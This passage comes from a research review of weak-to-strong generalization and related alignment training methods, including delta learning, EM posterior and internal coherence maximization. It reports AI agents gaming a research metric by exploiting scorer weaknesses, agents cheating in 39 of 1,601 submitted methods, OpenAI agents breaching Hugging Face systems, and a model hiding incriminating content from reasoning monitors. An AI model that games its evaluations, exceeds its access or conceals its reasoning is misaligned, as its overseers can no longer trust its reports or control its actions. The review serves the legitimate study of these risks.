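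Nemotron is therefore a clear case of level 1. Although NVIDIA filtered the weak data and repeated the process, this doesn't reach level 2, because the filter was trained on human ratings. It added better supervision instead of getting more out of the weak teacher. The aim was also far from level 3. NVIDIA wanted cheaper data for ordinary assistant tasks, and its trained annotators could grade the finished model's answers to 136 test prompts.

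### Learning from the difference between two weak models

A year later, Geng, Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 and two universities published a method that does fit level 2. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), they proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two poor answers, even when imitating the better answer would make the model worse.

The researchers first tried this on something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant, wrote about 5.9 per response. When they finetuned it to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. They then switched to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more likely relative to another. Trained to prefer three headings over two, the assistant wrote 81.1 per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had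 learned from the difference between the two responses to write more headings, and it wrote far more than either example contained. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter assistant that had not yet had preference training. A small model wrote the preferred response to each prompt and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected response. Nobody checked which response was actually better. Before this training, the student averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks:

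| Writers of preferred and rejected responses | Score of the preferred writer | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Many stronger models, ranked by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Training on responses from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on a standard dataset for which GPT-4o's ratings alone cost about $10,000. However, the model that wrote the preferred responses in that pair was already about as good as the student. The first two rows of the table are better evidence for weak supervision, because those students gained 2.1 and 3.9 points from teachers that scored below them.

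Geng and colleagues also worked out when the method succeeds in a simple classification problem. Let a_c, a_r and a_0 measure how closely the preferred teacher, the rejected teacher and the student match the true rule, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The useful signal is:

(a_c − a_r) × (1 − a_0²)

Training helps if this signal is larger than a noise term, which grows when the difference between the teachers points toward the student's existing mistakes. The signal depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is, and it shrinks as the student improves. With a hypothetical gap of 0.2, the signal is 0.072 for a student at 0.8 and about 0.02 for a student at 0.95.

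The researchers expect the noise to be small because unrelated errors rarely line up in a model with many parameters. But Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that this holds for real teachers and students.

A later test was much less favorable. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of preference data. Training on responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised its average score by 4.80 points, while training on responses from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs. The models that wrote the preferred responses were larger than the student, so weak teachers can't explain the failure.

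Curci and colleagues blame writing style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%. Bullet points alone would then predict the preferred response 75% of the time, by their formula (1/2 + 1/2 × |0.7 − 0.2|). The student can therefore do well in training by learning to write bullet points instead of better answers, and collecting more data from the same two models won't help. Using more models to write the responses reduced the problem for most students, even without a judge.

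*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) traces part of the benefit on reasoning tasks to how well the steps of a solution fit together, so the useful difference within each pair may not be the final answer. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

Delta learning is a level 2 method, but Geng and colleagues tested it in research experiments on standard benchmarks. They left it to future work to train superhuman models from preferences over human-level answers.

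### Delta learning in a released model

Ai2 soon used delta learning to train its own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that Ai2 published along with their data, code and intermediate versions. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, generated the preferred responses, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones.

The researchers compared this method with imitation on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose average score during development was 70.3. Finetuning it on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the score to 64.5, while delta learning on the same responses raised it to 72.9, which confirms that the contrast mattered. But the weaker model only supplied examples of what to avoid. The student was learning from a stronger teacher, Qwen3 32B, which scored 83.2, and did not catch up with it.

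The larger chat model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, is a less clear case. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning turned off, wrote the preferred responses used in its preference training, which was done by delta learning. Before this training, the Olmo model beat Qwen3 32B, also with reasoning off, on 4 of the 20 benchmarks in Ai2's comparison. Afterward, it won on 12.

This is not a clean example of level 2, for two reasons. Qwen3 32B is the same size as the student and was trained on about six times as much text, so it was not a weak teacher in OpenAI's sense. Ai2 also mixed in other data at this stage, including responses ranked by a GPT model and conversations that ended with a GPT-4o answer, so the results can't be attributed to delta learning alone.

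Ai2 used the method because imitation had stopped helping and there were too few open reasoning models to build a varied pool of responses for an AI judge to rank. Weak models also helped in training the chat models. When Ai2 upgraded the judge and the models writing the responses, results got worse, probably because nearly all the responses were now good and there was little contrast between them. Ai2 fixed this by including responses from weak models in every set and choosing the worst response as the rejected one. For ordinary chat, it also limited differences in response length, because larger models write longer responses and students had been learning to do the same. Curci and colleagues later analyzed this kind of stylistic shortcut.

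Olmo 3 also contains a case of level 1 that doesn't involve delta learning. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned off scored responses to general chat prompts, which made up about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning models. Olmo 3.1 32B Think outscores that judge on all 16 benchmarks Ai2 reports for both, so a weaker model's judgments helped train a stronger released model. It is hard to tell how much they helped, because most of the other prompts had answers a program could check. A model can also be a good judge of chat responses without being good at mathematics.

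### Weak teachers under another name

Alibaba also used a weaker teacher to train its flagship model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, though the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) doesn't present the method as weak-to-strong generalization. To give the model a "cold start" in reasoning, Alibaba had an older and smaller model, QwQ-32B, write several solutions to each problem. Alibaba then removed solutions with wrong final answers, obvious guessing or heavy repetition, and finetuned the new model on a selection of the rest.

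Alibaba used as few examples and training steps as possible in this stage so that it wouldn't limit what the model could learn later. This resembles stopping early to keep a student from copying its teacher, but the student doesn't seem to have overtaken its teacher, QwQ-32B, at this point. When reinforcement learning began, the flagship scored 70.1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with QwQ-32B's published score of 79.5. Training on 3,995 problems with automatic checks then raised the flagship's score to 85.1. The test conditions may have differed slightly, but checked answers seem to explain the gain better than generalization from weak data does.

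An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also graded the new models' responses on some general tasks by comparing each response with a reference answer. This is an easier problem than the one OpenAI studied, because a grader that is given the answer needs much less ability than one that has to work it out.

These cases suggest that level 1 is fairly common among developers that describe their training in detail. A new model often has to learn from older ones, because those are what the company has. Searching technical reports for "weak-to-strong" would find Nemotron but miss the use of QwQ-32B.

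### How far the public record goes

OpenAI discloses much less about its own models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's data and training in a few short paragraphs, which explain that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A separate paragraph on alignment training describes teaching the model to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, to many realistic situations. Neither passage mentions weak-to-strong generalization.

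Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) named two main classes of alignment training in practical use. One is reinforcement learning in which a grader, usually another AI, rewards behavior consistent with a set of written principles. The other builds on what a model learns in pretraining, for example by adding texts that encourage aligned behavior. He did not list weak-to-strong generalization, although OpenAI started that line of research.

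This is decent evidence that the method isn't a main part of OpenAI's alignment training, but it doesn't rule out smaller uses. Pachocki was describing broad classes, and system cards mostly report safety tests. He also didn't specify how capable the AI graders are. If OpenAI uses an older or smaller model to grade a new one, that would be level 1, even if the company calls it something else.

The sample is also small. For Alibaba it consists of the Qwen3 report and a later report on its vision models, and for OpenAI, the system card and Pachocki's essay. It does not include Anthropic, Google or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, whose technical reports and system cards could contain other cases. Anthropic has tried related methods on Claude models in research trials. The three developers with documented uses of weaker models also published the most about their training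 recipes, so the lack of examples from more secretive companies may only reflect what they choose to publish.

### What these developers use instead

The methods that the four developers describe most fully are distillation, verifiable rewards and AI feedback. Each meets a different need.

Distillation uses a large model to train smaller ones, the opposite of weak-to-strong training. Alibaba fully trained its largest Qwen3 models and then used them to teach six smaller ones. The small models first learned from responses the large ones had generated. They then generated their own responses, and training adjusted their next-word probabilities toward those of the large model. This took a tenth of the computing time of the full four-stage process and gave better results. Alibaba also used distillation for its vision models, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) again credits it with reducing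 the computing needed to train small models. A company that already has a strong model to teach with has no reason to rely on a weaker one.

Verifiable rewards provide accurate feedback on difficult tasks without a supervisor who could do them. For Olmo 3, a program compares mathematical answers with a reference, runs code against test cases, and checks whether a response meets each constraint in the instructions. The checker can be far less capable than the model, and it works just as well when the model outperforms every available teacher, provided someone can supply a correct answer or a good test. Ai2 had to use AI to build some of those tests. It ran generated test cases against generated solutions, kept only problems whose solutions passed more than 80% of the tests, and removed the tests that the solutions failed.

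Many requests have no reference answer, and a program can't easily determine whether an assistant gave tactful advice or stayed within the limits of its task. Alibaba uses a reward model trained on human preferences for some of these cases. In the approach Pachocki described, people decide the written principles, and AI graders apply them to far more behavior than people could review.

AI feedback is the closest of the three to the problem Burns and colleagues set out to study, because the grader has to judge behavior that may be hard to evaluate. Pachocki considers AI feedback very effective in the average case but brittle, since it depends on training covering the right situations and on the model generalizing from them. His example was a security incident in which OpenAI's agents got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents respected a ban on manipulating people but took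 other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

OpenAI therefore also needs a way to find out how a model has generalized, and Pachocki said such checks are arguably more important than the training methods. The company has bet mainly on monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer, but he reported that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

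## What happened when Anthropic tried such methods on its Claude models?

Anthropic has published trials of two related methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The first corrects a weak teacher's labels before the student trains on them, and it made no measurable difference. The second uses no teacher and trains the model on labels it generates itself. An assistant trained this way was about as good on average as one trained on human labels. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, worked on both studies, and Collin Burns worked on the second.

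### Nine AI agents and a PGR of 0.97

The correction method came out of an attempt to automate research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the weak-to-strong problem to a team of AI agents. The problem suited the agents because, unlike most alignment problems, it has a single number they could try to raise, PGR. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses is better, as in OpenAI's reward-modeling test. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base the strong student.

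To set a baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training the student on all the weak labels
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- training it on labels derived from its own untrained answers, without the teacher
- training it to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The authors also tested the student with a carefully optimized prompt and no finetuning, a comparison that many earlier studies left out.

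Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in separate workspaces, sharing their findings and code. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and let it choose its own experiments. The agents submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. A team of agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline.

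The comparison favored the agents, which could invent new methods and had much more time, while the two authors tuned existing ones. If the authors each worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total. The result is more interesting for what it suggests about preference data, where OpenAI's best methods had left most of the gap unclosed.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code. In both tasks, the student judged whether a solution was correct rather than writing one. The researchers could adjust each method's settings but not its design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the judgments the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

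### Why 0.97 probably overstates the progress

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. A test set gives a fair estimate only if nobody uses it to choose between methods, and the agents used it constantly. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that it had in effect become a validation set.

If agents score 100 equally good methods, and each score has a random error of about 0.03, the highest score will be roughly 0.08 too high by luck alone. The numbers in this example are invented, and an error of that size couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. But some agents built new attempts on lucky earlier ones, which lets the error grow.

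The result of one of the simpler methods gives reason to suspect that repeated scoring helped. The method trains the student on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then on all the labels at half the learning rate, and it scored 0.68. The researchers had also tuned a method based on confident labels, but it scored no more than 0.23. Either the second stage helps a great deal, or the agents found settings that happened to suit this test.

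Some agents also gamed the metric by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system, which raised their scores without the student learning more from its teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the authors had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the authors changed the environment. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit were about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

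The scores on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents hadn't developed the two methods on those tasks. But they still come from small models making yes-or-no judgments, and the drop from 0.97 to 0.47 on code is large.

### How the method tried on Claude works

For the trial on Claude, the researchers chose a method called EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden values, in this case the correct labels, and refitting a model to those estimates.

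1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, A or B. Repeat the question with several prompts and with the responses in both orders, and record how strongly the student favors one answer each time.
2. Describe each comparison by a few features: how confident the teacher is, how strongly the student leans on average, how much its answers vary between prompts, and whether it agrees with the teacher.
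3. Estimate how often the teacher errs on comparisons with those features. No correct labels are available, so the method looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule. This gives a probability that A is better, which becomes the new label. The method softens the labels it is unsure of.
5. Finetune the student on the new labels. Use its improved predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, recompute the labels and train again. The agents' version did two rounds.

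As an invented example, suppose the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On comparisons like this one, the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The new probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the method overrules the teacher. With a more reliable teacher, one that chooses B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% when A is better, the probability for A falls to 0.21 and the teacher's label stands.

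OpenAI's confidence loss gave the student's predictions the same weight on every example at any given point in training, whereas EM posterior estimates how much to trust the teacher on each comparison.

### No measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues adapted the method to a dataset of helpfulness preferences and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Their best configuration raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They reported no teacher score or ceiling for this test, so its PGR can't be calculated.

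Their explanation is that the base model's preferences between the two responses were too weak. In the worked example, if the student assigns equal probability to A and B being better, the probability for A becomes 0.4 with the unreliable teacher and 0.1 with the reliable one, so the teacher's choice of B stands in both cases. A student with no preference can't correct any labels, so the method does little more than ordinary training on the weak labels.

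The researchers suspected that they had failed to bring out what the model knew, not that the method had reached a fundamental limit. They had asked only for a single token, "A" or "B", and had not tried alternatives such as letting the model reason before answering or scoring longer continuations.

OpenAI's researchers had suggested a similar cause, low salience, for their poor reward-modeling results. Anthropic's trial used only one dataset and one way of asking, so it doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

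Anthropic describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective on its news page, but as one of their top-performing ideas in its technical post. The technical post is probably right, because it identifies the method as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, while the best method had reached 0.97 and another 0.93. The disappointing result therefore did not come from the method that had done best and had also worked on mathematics and code.

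### Labels that predict one another

In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had introduced a way to train a model with no outside labels at all. Internal coherence maximization, or ICM, searches for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to the pretrained model. It came from the same project as the experiment on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The algorithm tries to maximize this score:

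score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the pretrained model gives that label after seeing the other examples with their labels. The researchers call the sum mutual predictability. A label with a probability of 0.9 adds −0.11 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.2 adds −1.61, so less probable labels lower the score more. α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions, and the researchers started it at 50.

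Labels can score well on mutual predictability if they are all "true", because each one is then easy to predict from the rest. The penalty for contradictions prevents this. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. Without the penalty, the search almost always collapsed on Alpaca, a dataset of comparisons between assistant responses.

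Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. Start with a few examples and give them random labels.
2. Pick another example and let the model label it in light of the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises the score. Early in the search, sometimes accept a change that lowers the score, so that the search can escape from a poor start. Do this less and less often as the search goes on.
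5. Repeat, revisiting earlier examples as needed, then finetune the model on the finished labels.

With Llama 3 base models, Wen and colleagues matched training on the datasets' own labels in three tasks: checking mathematics solutions, recognizing common misconceptions and choosing the more helpful response. ICM also beat training on labels from crowdworkers. The errors in its labels seem relatively harmless, because labels with the same overall accuracy but random errors always worked worse as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspected that ICM's labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

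ICM can only find concepts the base model has already learned. The researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at finding it. Nothing in the base model marks sun poems as better, and ICM uses no outside labels to show that someone prefers them. A company could have the same problem with any preference that differs from what the model has learned to treat as good.

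*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that fits both results. It argues that methods like ICM get their supervision from pretraining, and proves a worst-case guarantee on accuracy that is tightest when the pretrained model closely matches the process that generates correct answers. The guarantee covers learning from a mix of labeled and unlabeled data, with an objective closely related but not identical to ICM's. On this theory, ICM fails to learn a preference for sun poems because nothing in pretraining reflects it.

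The ICM researchers described unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which developers ignore weak human supervision instead of trying to learn from it. But ICM falls outside OpenAI's original definition because no weaker model supplies the labels.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues first tried ICM on assistant training with Claude Haiku models. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data used to train the released Claude 3.5 Haiku and discarded the human labels. After ICM labeled 6,000 of the comparisons, they trained a reward model on those, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while one trained on the human labels scored 72.2%.

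The researchers then trained a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant against each reward model, a step OpenAI had left out. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against the human-supervised one when scored with the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons against the human-supervised one. Anthropic had trained the released model for much longer, on more data and with a stronger reward model.

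In a 2026 revision of the study, the researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4. They also described a version of ICM for large datasets, because the original has to fit all the labeled examples into one prompt and a single assistant conversation can run to thousands of tokens. The new version splits the data into parts and relabels each one using a model finetuned on all the others. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the rest to fit.

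The researchers again trained a reward model on the model's own labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

The results for the reward models themselves are less favorable to ICM. When each method had about 5,000 comparisons, ICM slightly outperformed human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on average with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the difference came from two hard test sets, one of chat responses and one of math. Most reward models scored close to chance on them, while the Sonnet 4 model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

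ICM did better when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabeled comparisons, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet 4. The researchers expect methods like this to overtake human supervision once models are broadly superhuman. But in these tests the stronger model gained less from replacing human labels with ICM, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

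### Simpler rivals and trouble reproducing ICM

Matching the results of correct labels on the public benchmarks was easier than it looked. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested much simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On Alpaca, a model shown one example with a random label scored within a point of a model shown several examples with correct labels. Finetuning the model on its own initial answers, after removing contradictions, almost matched finetuning on correct labels for both Alpaca and mathematics checking.

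These comparisons used small training sets. When the researchers used over ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while most of the simple methods didn't improve and some collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. Anthropic's own trials had mixed results, with ICM winning with the full Haiku dataset but losing with 5,000 comparisons on Sonnet 4.

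Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's published results with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the correct labels. The original authors confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar problems.

The amount of computation ICM needs was another obstacle. It usually takes two to four search steps per example, and each step evaluates every example labeled so far, so the computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four high-end processors. A simple method, which feeds the model's answers back to it as examples, labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. The version of ICM Anthropic wrote for large datasets avoids the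 quadratic growth by finetuning once for each part of the data.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models predict a number instead of a word. In the blog-post test, the untrained model scored about 75% in the new experiments and about 65% in the original ones. The researchers weren't sure why, but the prompt may be part of the reason. If the higher figure is right, the model had less hidden ability for ICM to bring out than the original results suggested.

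Real data would probably be harder still. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested the feedback method just described, which labels about as accurately as ICM, but did not test ICM. In one test, a model had to recognize malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. A developer looking for rare misbehavior would have data like this. Only one method rated a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one over 75% of the time, and it had learned from labeled examples of an easier task. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

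### How ready the two methods were

| | EM posterior | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Weak teacher, corrected using the student's opinion | The model itself |
| Result with open models | PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences | Matched correct labels on three tasks |
| What researchers trained from Claude Sonnet 4 | A model that predicts preferences | A reward model, then an assistant |
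| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 points, within noise | Matched human labels on average |

ICM came much closer to practical use than EM posterior. It supplied the labels for a reward model, and the assistant trained against that reward model performed well. EM posterior was not used to train an assistant.

The ICM result also gives some support to the idea that Anthropic asked Claude the wrong way in the EM trial. Both methods depend on Claude Sonnet 4's ability to judge which response is better. EM posterior starts by asking the model about each comparison separately, while ICM lets it learn from all the other comparisons before settling on a label. If ICM found a usable signal in the base model, the questions in the EM trial may have failed to draw it out. The argument is weaker if the trials used different comparisons, since some preferences are more salient than others.

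Wen and colleagues wrote that ICM gives developers limited control over the resulting model, so people still have to specify the task or write the principles. They suggested using ICM within constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow a written list of principles. ICM would label which response follows a principle better, and people would check that the model had understood the principle as intended.

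Anthropic has not reported using either method in a released model. The ICM trials used data from a released model's training, but the resulting assistants were used only for comparison. NVIDIA, by contrast, released the Nemotron-4 models that it had trained partly on data from a weaker model.

### The August 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's next study of automated research included a test on a production model, but it did not test EM posterior or ICM. In that study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy, mostly in small open models. The agents' methods relied largely on each model's own outputs and rule-based labels, not on a weak teacher.

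The researchers also fixed some of the problems with the April scores. Agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each problem secret. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods and did not report any of those 39 as a winner.

For the production test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. After each attempt, it received a score from Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model tries to provoke misbehavior and a judge grades the responses.

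Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through full alignment training, closed 72%.

The comparison is biased in favor of the automated method, because Sonnet 5 had optimized its data against the same audit that produced the final score. In the experiments on small models, the researchers had used Petri only for the final test. They also didn't check whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model would normally go through.

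Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure. That figure appears to compare numbers of training examples. If so, it leaves out the resources used for more than 50 attempts and audits, and anything production training achieves that the audit doesn't measure.

A weaker model did help align a stronger one in this test, which was the original goal. But Sonnet 5 got a new score after every attempt, from an audit that could already detect the misbehavior, whereas OpenAI's student models had only the weak labels to learn from.

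## Does the low uptake reflect commercial neglect or an immature method?

Three years after OpenAI's paper, no developer has documented using weak-to-strong generalization to supervise work that people can't judge. Perhaps companies neglected a safety problem that earned them no money, or perhaps the method doesn't work well enough yet. Companies may also have had good enough substitutes, or they may use the method without saying so. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

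| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Neglect | Companies withhold staff and computing power, and promising results get no follow-up. |
| Immaturity | Results are weak or inconsistent even when the people involved want the method to work. |
| Substitutes | Companies use other feedback while people or programs can check the work, and take more interest in weak supervision as checking gets harder. |
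| Hidden use | Examples turn up wherever developers describe their training in detail, and staff at secretive companies don't describe the problem as unsolved. |

The method's immaturity explains its low uptake by product teams better than commercial neglect does. But companies have also run so few large-scale tests that nobody knows how well the method could work.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. OpenAI described the team as its main research bet on the problem and gave it four years to find a solution. The team also aimed to understand how models generalize human oversight to tasks that people can't supervise, which is the question behind the weak-to-strong experiments.

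The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

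It is harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power by May 2024 and still kept its word. The company had also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Still, if OpenAI was saving most of the computing power for later, it was odd to break up the team that was supposed to lead the work.

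The sources disagreed about when the computing shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work at the company, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, internal politics was partly to blame, and the shortage is weaker evidence of how the company judged the research commercially.

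Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities. In posts quoted by CNN (2024), he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment.

OpenAI replied that spreading the team's members across its research groups would help it meet its superalignment goals. The company told CNN that it had begun doing so in the preceding weeks, so the breakup may not have been just a reaction to the resignations. Altman agreed with Leike that there was much more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer statement, which appears in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They promised rigorous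 testing and safety research "targeting different timescales", and named scalable oversight as a hard, unsolved problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they were also willing to delay releases until models met the company's safety bar. The statement did not mention the 20% pledge.

All this is good evidence that OpenAI gave long-term alignment research less support than it had led people to expect, but weaker evidence about weak-to-strong generalization in particular. One source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but the article doesn't identify those ideas. Burns had said that the weak-to-strong experiments needed little computing power, so the team could have kept looking for better methods with small models. A shortage would have been a bigger obstacle to training a full-size assistant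 against a reward model that had learned from weak labels, a step the paper left out.

Losing the team may have done more damage than losing the computing power. The team broke up five months after publishing the paper, so its members had little time to follow up on their results together.

### Which safety research pays

One company's internal dispute can't show whether the whole industry neglects this kind of research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted the papers by approach and considered how each approach could help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful.

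A review of AI safety research placed OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper under "enhancing human feedback", which covers ways to train models when people may struggle to judge the output. This was the largest category, with 31 papers (39% of the total). The review found only one paper on building deliberately misaligned models for study, and none on keeping possibly misaligned models under control.

The counts are rough. After Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the study on the forum LessWrong, a commenter found that it had left out about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. Even so, companies hadn't abandoned the broad area that includes weak-to-strong generalization.

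But the category is broad, ranging from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which already made assistants more useful, to debate, which was mostly not ready for use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor the techniques that were nearly ready, because their benefits would come sooner and were more certain. They didn't say where weak-to-strong generalization falls in this range. OpenAI had called its own techniques proofs of concept, which suggests they belong closer to debate.

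A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025), has a similar limitation. It uses 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 to compare companies with universities. Its definition of alignment research includes ordinary finetuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, so a company could publish a lot of "alignment" research by improving its current assistant, without working on how to supervise a more capable one.

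Commercial incentives also make neglect hard to separate from immaturity. When a company passes over a method because the method needs years of further research, the company is making a commercial decision based on that immaturity.

Companies can have reasons to fund such research even if it won't improve a product soon. For example, a company that wants to hire people like Leike has to let them work on the problems they care about. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI, and wrote that his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research". Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers.

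### What a working method would be worth

Suppose a company could replace its human ratings with a weak model's labels and get an equally good assistant. It would save time and money, so it should adopt the method even if it had no interest in safety.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and spread because it also made models more helpful. Pachocki observed in 2026 that advances in alignment have generally been closely tied to advances in AI as a whole, and gave this technique as an example. NVIDIA's use of conversations written by Mixtral also shows that developers are willing to use a weak teacher when it saves them work.

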